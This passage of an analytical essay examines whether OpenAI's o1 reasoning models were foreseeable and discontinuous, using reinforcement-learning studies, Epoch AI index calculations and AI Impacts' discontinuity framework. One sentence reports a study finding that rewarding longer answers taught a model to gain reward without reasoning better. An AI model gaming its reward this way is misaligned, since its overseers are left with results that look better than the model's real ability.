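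The plain version was sufficient but not the best possible, and researchers have since used it as a starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops even the format reward and rewards only correctness. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a further signal and beats the version with outcome rewards by 6.0 points across five mathematics tests (error range 1.6 to 10.6).

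### The precedents beside the outcome

The table compares what a reader could have taken from the precedents at the end of 2023 with what happened.

| Claim | Games | Language models to 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steps help | No evidence | Yes, for large models | Yes |
| 2. More inference compute keeps helping | Yes, in Go and Hex | Yes with a good checker; voting soon levelled off | Yes, on o1's AIME curve |
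| 3. Training on checked reasoning works | Yes, by learning from search and results | Yes, with modest gains | Yes, with a gain of 62 points for R1-Zero |
| 4. One stream is enough | No, the strongest programs used outside search | Mostly no, the best scores used many attempts | Yes for R1-Zero; OpenAI has not published o1's training method |
| 5. Gains reach beyond games and formal mathematics | No evidence | Some, in science and common sense | Yes for programming and science questions |
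| 6. By about 2024 | No evidence | Fast progress, but no date | Yes, in September 2024 |

Evidence from games pointed to the right answer on claims 2 and 3 but the wrong one on claim 4. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer* calls o1 the most general merger so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. The comparison fits learning from rewards, but AlphaGo also used a program that tried out moves, and R1-Zero had no equivalent.

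The difference lies in what the networks produce. A Go network only evaluates positions, so somebody has to write a separate program to play out the alternatives and remember the results. A language model can write down an idea, work through it, note that it fails and start on another, all in the same text. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search. The scratchpad experiments of 2021 had already shown that a model can use its own text as memory, so a reader could have seen that the search might move inside the chain of thought. But no argument from Go could settle whether a model rewarded only for its final answer would learn to search there.

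## Why it came in 2024 and not in 2022

Thane Ruthenis thought the idea behind o1 was obvious once "let's think step by step" had spread in 2022. He couldn't see why OpenAI hadn't tried it on GPT-3 and then built it into GPT-4, or why Google DeepMind, which tries many unusual experiments at once, hadn't done so first. He guessed that the plain method fails without some unknown trick. DeepSeek has since shown that the models of late 2024 didn't need one, but this doesn't explain why nobody succeeded earlier.

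There are four other possible explanations. The models of 2022 may have been too weak to learn from this kind of training. The details of the training may have been hard to get right. Companies may have put their money and attention into larger models. Or they may have lacked problems with checkable answers and software for long outputs. Outsiders can't test these directly by running DeepSeek's recipe on GPT-3 or PaLM, because OpenAI and Google never released their weights. Experiments on smaller open models test parts of each explanation.

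### Too few right answers to learn from

Noam Brown told the Latent Space podcast that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. He said that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. The hosts went further and wrote that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4, though they called the need for GPT-4 an untested hypothesis. Brown thought reasoning models "could have happened earlier".

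Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, put the threshold higher. He thought that before o1, even models at GPT-4's level could not write useful reasoning at great length. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained why this would block the training. If each step is too unreliable, long chains go wrong, and the model rarely reaches a right answer that training can reward.

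DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at a problem and learns nothing if they all fail. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^16

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one of 16 is right | Attempts needed, on average, per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,010 |
| 1% | 14.9% | about 108 |
| 10% | 81.5% | about 20 |

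At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of the computation spent on writing attempts is wasted. But low success rates can't explain the delay by themselves. In 2022 PaLM solved 57% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and Minerva solved 34% of MATH problems, so training either model on those problems would have produced plenty of rewards. Those problems have fairly short solutions, though. Long reasoning helps most on harder problems such as those on the AIME, and even GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of those in 2024.

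### The same training on older and weaker models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied DeepSeek's method to ten open models, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of these models solved before and after training.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 21.2 to 75.0 | 4.2 to 15.8 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
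| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2024 | 28.4 to 78.5 | 19.4 to 39.6 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 39.7 to 79.2 | 13.6 to 23.0 | 0.2 to 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 92.9 to 95.9 | 68.6 to 82.4 | 4.5 to 27.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2025 | 78.6 to 92.0 | 43.6 to 70.6 | 0.5 to 13.1 |

Training produced large gains on GSM8K partly by improving how the models presented their answers, because untrained models often ignore instructions or fail to stop writing. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the ten models, became more accurate but did not learn to reason at length. Its answers got longer because they filled with gibberish in several languages. DeepSeekMath 7B is the same size, but its answers grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and it checked its work three to four times as often. Checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of Mistral Small's answers before training and in about half of them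 afterward.

The threshold therefore can't be a matter of size alone. DeepSeekMath 7B had trained on a vast amount of mathematical text, and by June 2022 Google had given Minerva, a far larger model, the same kind of training. Minerva already solved a third of MATH problems, although with a more helpful prompt than Zeng and colleagues used. It would probably have gained something from this method too. If its gains had resembled those of DeepSeekMath 7B, it would have scored higher on MATH and sometimes checked its work, but still failed nearly every AIME problem.

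DeepSeek's failed early trials suggest a higher size threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the models, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters, repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Clear gains appeared only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B again suggests that mathematical training can partly make up for a model's small size.

Small models can also reason at length if they are trained on examples from a model that already does. DeepSeek fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and it solved 50.4% of AIME problems. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Llama model of the same size and got 0.2%. The comparison is uneven because they trained on only about 8,000 problems, but it shows that the small model had enough capacity for long reasoning and that reinforcement learning failed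 to produce it. In 2022, R1 did not yet exist to supply the examples.

### Habits a model needs beforehand

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied what makes this discovery possible. They trained two models of 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

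The researchers counted four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Llama matched or beat Qwen after reinforcement learning when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of these habits. The examples worked just as well when their final answers were wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so Llama needed the habits and not just more tokens.

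This weakens the case that the models of 2022 were too weak. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write their examples, but people could have written similar ones in 2022. The habits are rare even in mathematical text from the web, so a model might well not learn them unaided, but a developer who knew they were missing could have added them with little effort. However, the experiment mainly covers one puzzle, and its Llama model also dates from 2024. A 2022 model might have copied the habits without using them well.

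Models don't always need such examples. In a path-finding task, *Let Me Think!* (2025) found that models trained only on short chains sometimes wrote longer ones, backtracking to recover from a wrong turn even though no training example had shown this. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behavior that first appears by accident, but it doesn't always. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a Qwen mathematics model more accurate without making it recheck its work more often.

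### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, then the model's earlier training limited what any recipe could have achieved in 2022. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning does only this. They compared the share of problems that models solved at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

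In another of their experiments, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained version's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. That last test used only two AIME problems, so it is the weakest part of the argument.

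In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a model given many attempts can reach right answers through bad reasoning. They had another model judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

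Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read solutions by hand and found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test. But Zeng and colleagues found that training put Mistral Small 13 to 30 points ahead of its original version for up to 128 attempts, even when the reasoning wasn't judged. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. Mistral Small almost never checked its work before this training, whereas most of the models that Yue and colleagues used came from the Qwen2.5 family, whose larger models already did. The disagreement continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued against Yue and colleagues.

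Large gains were possible in 2022 even on the pessimistic view that the method only brings out ability a model already has. Minerva already reached the right answer to most MATH problems when it had enough attempts.

Wen and colleagues' theory suggests why a weaker model might nevertheless have learned little. Suppose a share c of its attempts contain sound reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average score that DeepSeek's method gives to a sound attempt is

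(1 − c)(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Take c as 10%. A model with an α of 90% and a β of 10% gets 18% of its answers right, and its sound attempts score 1.87 on average. A weaker model slips up more often after sound reasoning and guesses more luckily after bad reasoning. If its α is 30% and its β is 20%, it gets 21% of its answers right, but its sound attempts score only 0.22. The two models look equally good on a test, yet the reward for reasoning well is more than eight times weaker in the second.

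### Details that were easy to get wrong

The training recipe has few steps, but small changes can make it fail. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that results depended heavily on the training settings, and that directly rewarding longer answers could teach a model to earn more reward without reasoning any better. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) cites several studies in which a model's answers became less varied early in training, which limited its exploration later.

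Zeng and colleagues identified three more problems. Training failed when the problems were too hard for the model. Strict rules about answer format discouraged exploration, especially in models that followed instructions poorly. Fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions before reinforcement learning, as was standard until R1, left models less able to develop long reasoning.

The finding about fine-tuning may explain much of the delay. Havrilla and colleagues at Meta started their best runs from models fine-tuned on human solutions, and DeepSeek's experiment in early 2024 started from a model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then added about five points in each case. A sensible researcher would have fine-tuned first to make training easier, and could then have concluded from such small gains that reinforcement learning had little to offer.

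Brown's account is also consistent with researchers needing time to find the right details. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's reinforcement learning work before he joined had some success but did not produce a reasoning model, and that later work built on it. Faster and more capable models also made experiments easier to repeat, so models and methods improved together. This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

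### Money and attention

Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1 cost only about $1 million in computation. Even if the price had been several times higher in 2022, a large company could have paid it. But besides the successful run, a company also has to pay for failed attempts and for researchers who could be working on something else.

Brown said OpenAI put the vast majority of its resources into larger training runs. Computing power was scarcer in 2023 than later, so expanding the work on reasoning meant taking resources from other teams, and staff argued about whether it deserved them.

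That still leaves Ruthenis's question about DeepMind. One of the Latent Space hosts recalled David Luan, a former OpenAI manager, saying that Google had been slow to build large language models because it divided its computing power among its researchers, so nobody could pool enough for a large, risky project. Brown agreed that other laboratories had worked more like universities. This is only suggestive, because Luan and Brown had both worked for a rival of Google's and Luan was describing an earlier race.

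Divided effort seems to explain the delay better than a lack of money does. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, having already worked on reinforcement learning for mathematics for most of a year. Once OpenAI had shown that the gains were large, other companies no longer had to wonder whether the work was worth doing.

### Problems and software

A shortage of checkable problems is the least convincing explanation. Zeng and colleagues trained all ten models on problems from GSM8K and MATH, using only about 8,000 for each level of difficulty. Both datasets date from 2021, so a laboratory could have used the same problems in 2022.

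Software for long outputs probably mattered more for the final product than for the first signs of success. Training on answers as long as R1-Zero's would have been a serious engineering problem in 2022. But DeepSeekMath 7B had learned to check its work by the time its answers averaged a little over 1,200 tokens. Researchers in 2021 and 2022 often capped answers at less than half that length, and they might have noticed the effect with a somewhat higher limit.

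### A measurement that would have helped

To predict the date (claim 6), a forecaster needed some sign that models were close to learning from this kind of training. Test scores were a poor guide, since a model can score well without learning much from its rewards. The gap between a model's accuracy in one attempt and in many was not much better. It indicated how much ability training might bring out, but Yue and colleagues found that six training algorithms all left one-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the original model's accuracy in 256 attempts.

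It would have been better to measure how often a model, unprompted, abandons a wrong approach and then reaches the right answer. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit only if it appears in successful attempts. If one attempt in a thousand contains a successful recovery, nearly all groups of 16 attempts will have none to learn from.

Anyone with access to GPT-4 in 2023 could have collected a few thousand of its solutions to hard problems, counted how often it recovered from a mistake, and compared that rate with GPT-3.5's. Huang and colleagues did something similar that year, but they asked models to review finished answers, which is a different skill. Even if the rate had risen, a forecaster could have estimated only a rough date from it, because the trend would have rested on two models and a few good examples can raise the rate immediately.

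The most informative test was to try the training and see whether accuracy and the length of the reasoning kept rising together. OpenAI had such results, and Brown recalls being convinced by "very conclusive signs of life" in October or November 2023, ten or eleven months before o1-preview. Outsiders could not run this test on GPT-4, because OpenAI let them fine-tune it only by imitation. They could run it on Llama 2, but Havrilla and colleagues found little effect there. At the end of 2023, a forecaster outside OpenAI could have seen that there was no obvious obstacle, but could not have told whether the wait would be one year or five.

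## Foreseeable and discontinuous are different questions

A development is foreseeable if earlier evidence justified expecting it. It is discontinuous if it raises some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The history of technology includes developments that were both, only one, or neither. People arguing about o1 often treat the two properties as opposites, assuming that a model with known precursors could not have been a leap, or that a model that surprised people must have been one.

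### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

years early = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention put the record 95 years ahead of the old trend.

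A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and a jump of 100 years or more counts as large. A jump is also "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside any plausible continuation, which is a matter of judgement.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, and ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

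### Four kinds of case

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes what people knew before many of the cases AI Impacts studied. AI Impacts did not sort the cases by how foreseeable they were, but these descriptions are enough to find an example of each combination of foreseeability and discontinuity.

| | Clear jump | No clear jump |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | First intercontinental missile, 1957 (about 500 years early) | Computer chess, 1984–2018 |
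| Not foreseeable a few years before | Superconductor at over 90 kelvin, 1987 (140 years early) | First ceramic superconductor, 1986 |

Before 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was a plane that flew at 288 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross, and nobody could have built a slow one first. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes and would eventually be fast enough to cross.

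Chess programs improved so steadily that extrapolation worked well. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives as its example a 2007 jump equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate, and the full investigation found no jump of more than ten years.

The bottom row covers superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that limit, and it was a ceramic, which was a surprising material for a superconductor. The discovery came 26 years early by the formula, but the earlier trend was too uneven for this to be a clear break. The clear break came a year later, when a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. The 1986 discovery surprised theorists more, even though it was the smaller jump on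 the chart, and by 1987 physicists had a reason to look for more.

A jump can also move from one row to the other as people learn more. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive to a level that the earlier trend would have taken about 7,000 more years to reach. A chemist extrapolating from TNT in 1930 had no reason to expect this, but the people running the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, were counting on this same jump.

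### o1 on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious measure to use when applying the formula to o1. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

In data that Epoch AI took from the index in September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, so the record had risen by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December.

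o1-preview: 5.8 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years early

o1: 12.7 ÷ 3.0 − 0.49 = 3.7 years early

Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds results. In its data from December 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and o1 scored 142.3. By those scores, o1 was 3.2 years early.

None of these figures is near ten years, so by AI Impacts' thresholds o1 was not even a moderate discontinuity. But a ten-year threshold is too coarse to be of much use here. To be ten years ahead of a trend rising 3 points a year, o1-preview would have had to score about 161, which no model did until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

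The earlier rate of progress is also uncertain. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and that range alone is consistent with anything from no progress to about 7 points a year. The record hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, then rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The table shows how much the result depends on the period used to set the expected rate.

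| Earlier rate taken from | Points a year | o1-preview, years early | o1, years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI's line through record-setting models without reasoning training, 2023 to early 2025 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's trend from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

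The second row measures distance from the fitted line, and the other rows measure from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody could have drawn that line in 2024, because it uses models released after o1, but it is still the best guide to what ordinary models would have achieved anyway. In mid-September 2024, o1-preview fell within the line's 90% prediction interval of 127.4 to 137.8. In mid-December, o1 was well above the interval of 129.0 to 139.2. If either release clearly broke with the trend, it was o1.

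A more direct check is when an ordinary model caught up. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, nearly five months later, which agrees with the half-year in the second row. This comparison may understate the lead, since later ordinary models could be trained on the output of reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 this way.

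### Which release, and which measure

The choice of release matters because OpenAI released its new models in stages. On the same day as o1-preview, it released o1-mini, a smaller model that scored slightly higher on the index, at 136.6. At 3 points a year, o1-mini was 2.0 years early, and o1 added another 1.7 years in December. If OpenAI had released only o1, the same progress would have appeared as a single jump of 3.7 years.

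Changing the measure can remove the jump. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes METR's figures, which rise from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every eight and a half months. At that pace, the record should have been 23.4 minutes when OpenAI released o1-preview in September. o1-preview reached 22.2, about three weeks behind the trend. Six weeks later, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.6 without reasoning training. In December, o1 reached 39.2, about three months ahead of the trend. These estimates are rough (o1-preview's interval runs from 12 to 41 minutes), but they give no sign of a jump in September.

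How early o1's score on MATH came depends on how progress is measured. The official record in the MATH forecasting contest rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to 69.6% a year later. If it had kept rising by 19.3 points a year, o1's 94.8% would have been only about five weeks early. But percentage points may be the wrong unit, because a five-point gain removes a tenth of the errors at 50% and half of them at 90%. If the logarithm of the odds of a right answer had kept rising at a constant rate instead, the same score would have been 1.3 years early.

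AI Impacts' older cases have the same problem. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was following the steeper curve that fits the Royal Navy's ships.

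### A jump or a faster climb

Epoch AI first looked for a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the index's record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The bend comes five months before o1-preview's release, and the 90% interval for its date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release.

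The April date for the bend is weak evidence that o1 did not start the acceleration. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so its fit could not show a jump. If scores had followed a slow line and then stepped up in September, the fitted bend would have had to come before September for the second line to get high enough. Some of the acceleration probably did begin before o1, because ordinary models set three records between April and June 2024.

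Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Some other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow a model only five attempts to write working code, showed no acceleration, though its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

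In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate of 6.4 points a year. Reasoning models then gain about 14 points a year, so the gap widens by nearly 8 points a year, and within about seven months the faster climb has added more to the gap than the jump did.

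Several of AI Impacts' cases followed a similar pattern. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 a year afterwards, yet no single record came ten years earlier than a straight line through all of them would predict. Of 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, Grace found 14 in which at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the fact that a jump happened is a better guide to what comes next than its size.

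### Nine times GPT-4o's training

The advance can also be measured in training compute instead of years. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a roughly tenfold gain took four steps, which are shown here for o1 on GPQA.

1. Collect the GPQA scores and training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of training compute.
3. Find the point on the curve where the score equals o1's, and read off the compute.
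4. Divide it by the compute used to train GPT-4o.

The answer was about 9. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA.

These figures may be too low. OpenAI's later models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. It therefore overestimates how much extra compute helps, and matching o1 seems to require less of it than it would.

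A gain of this size was typical of the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues had surveyed in 2023. But o1's gain was unusually broad, since many of the earlier techniques helped on only a few tests. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, only about a tenth of the benchmarks it could use showed essentially no gain. However, most benchmarks have short, easily checked answers, which suit reasoning models best. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

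Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that companies pay for much of this gain each time the model answers. In one case he analysed, reasoning training added about 1% to the cost of making the model, but most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer.

The split is more even in Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly a factor of 3 from each. Because longer thinking costs money, accuracy per dollar would still jump less than accuracy. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example of this difference, since AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

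### Does a worse version come first?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether to expect jumps like this at all. Their bet on an Olympiad gold medal came out of a longer dispute about the pace of AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the background to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, with each invention giving people a starting point for the next.

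In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a more specific reason to expect gradual progress. If a technology is valuable, many people will try to build it. A version that is slightly slower, more expensive or less reliable is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build that first. The good version then improves on something that already exists. Christiano was writing about AI's effect on the world as a whole, and he allows for exceptions, but one can apply his argument to a single advance such as o1.

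STaR is a good example of a weaker system preceding a stronger one. It was worse than o1 in nearly every respect, and DeepMind and DeepSeek produced stronger versions of it over the next two years. o1-preview was also a weaker version of o1.

Yudkowsky replies that people recognise precursors only afterwards. Once a technology has succeeded, someone can always find an earlier, weaker device that resembles it and describe the progress between them as smooth. That does not help anyone who has to choose in advance among many weak devices, most of which will lead nowhere.

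The record partly supports him, since the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues left out STaR. But Nye and colleagues had proposed similar training in 2021, and one of Reuters' sources named STaR as a precursor two months before o1-preview, though that source had inside information.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are largely answering different questions, the first about whether progress is gradual and the second about whether anyone can foresee it. Weaker versions can exist without anyone being able to pick them out in advance, and this was largely the case for o1.

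The word "slightly" makes Christiano's claim harder to assess. No published result fell between the modest gains of the precursors and the far larger one that DeepSeek later reported for R1-Zero. OpenAI may well have had intermediate versions, since its researchers saw convincing results in late 2023. If so, progress was smoother inside the company than it looked from outside. To test the claim on the next advance, someone would have to name beforehand the weak version, the test, and the size of gain that would count as "slightly worse".

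### From one property to the other

An advance can be foreseeable and still be a jump, as the intercontinental missile and o1 both were. Readers who believed the Strawberry report could expect a large gain, but that expectation didn't change how far o1's score was from the earlier trend.

A forecaster who only extends a curve will miss a jump in it, but one who also watches other curves may see it coming. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Planes had been getting faster for years but lacked the range to cross, so the record for crossing speed jumped when their range reached about 1,600 miles. Something similar may have happened with language models, if their reasoning steps were becoming more reliable before chains of many steps began to improve their answers.

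Foresight can also make a jump smaller. If more companies expect an advance, more will try to build it, and some will release weaker versions early. This is Christiano's mechanism, and it probably had little effect before o1, when few people outside OpenAI were betting on the plain method.

A surprising development isn't necessarily a discontinuous one, because surprise depends on what people expected as much as on what happened. In 2022, superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, with three years of progress still to come. Steady improvement over those years, at a rate they had underestimated, could have surprised them as much as a sudden leap. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, but it produced no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective, if unpleasant, drug.

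Surprise is good evidence of a jump only when the surprised people were extrapolating a well-measured trend. Nobody could have done that with Epoch AI's index in September 2024, because its scale depends on GPT-5, which was released eleven months later. Forecasters had scores on separate tests, and o1-preview's lead varied greatly between them. Its AIME score would have astonished anyone following that test, but its results on METR's tasks gave little reason for surprise.
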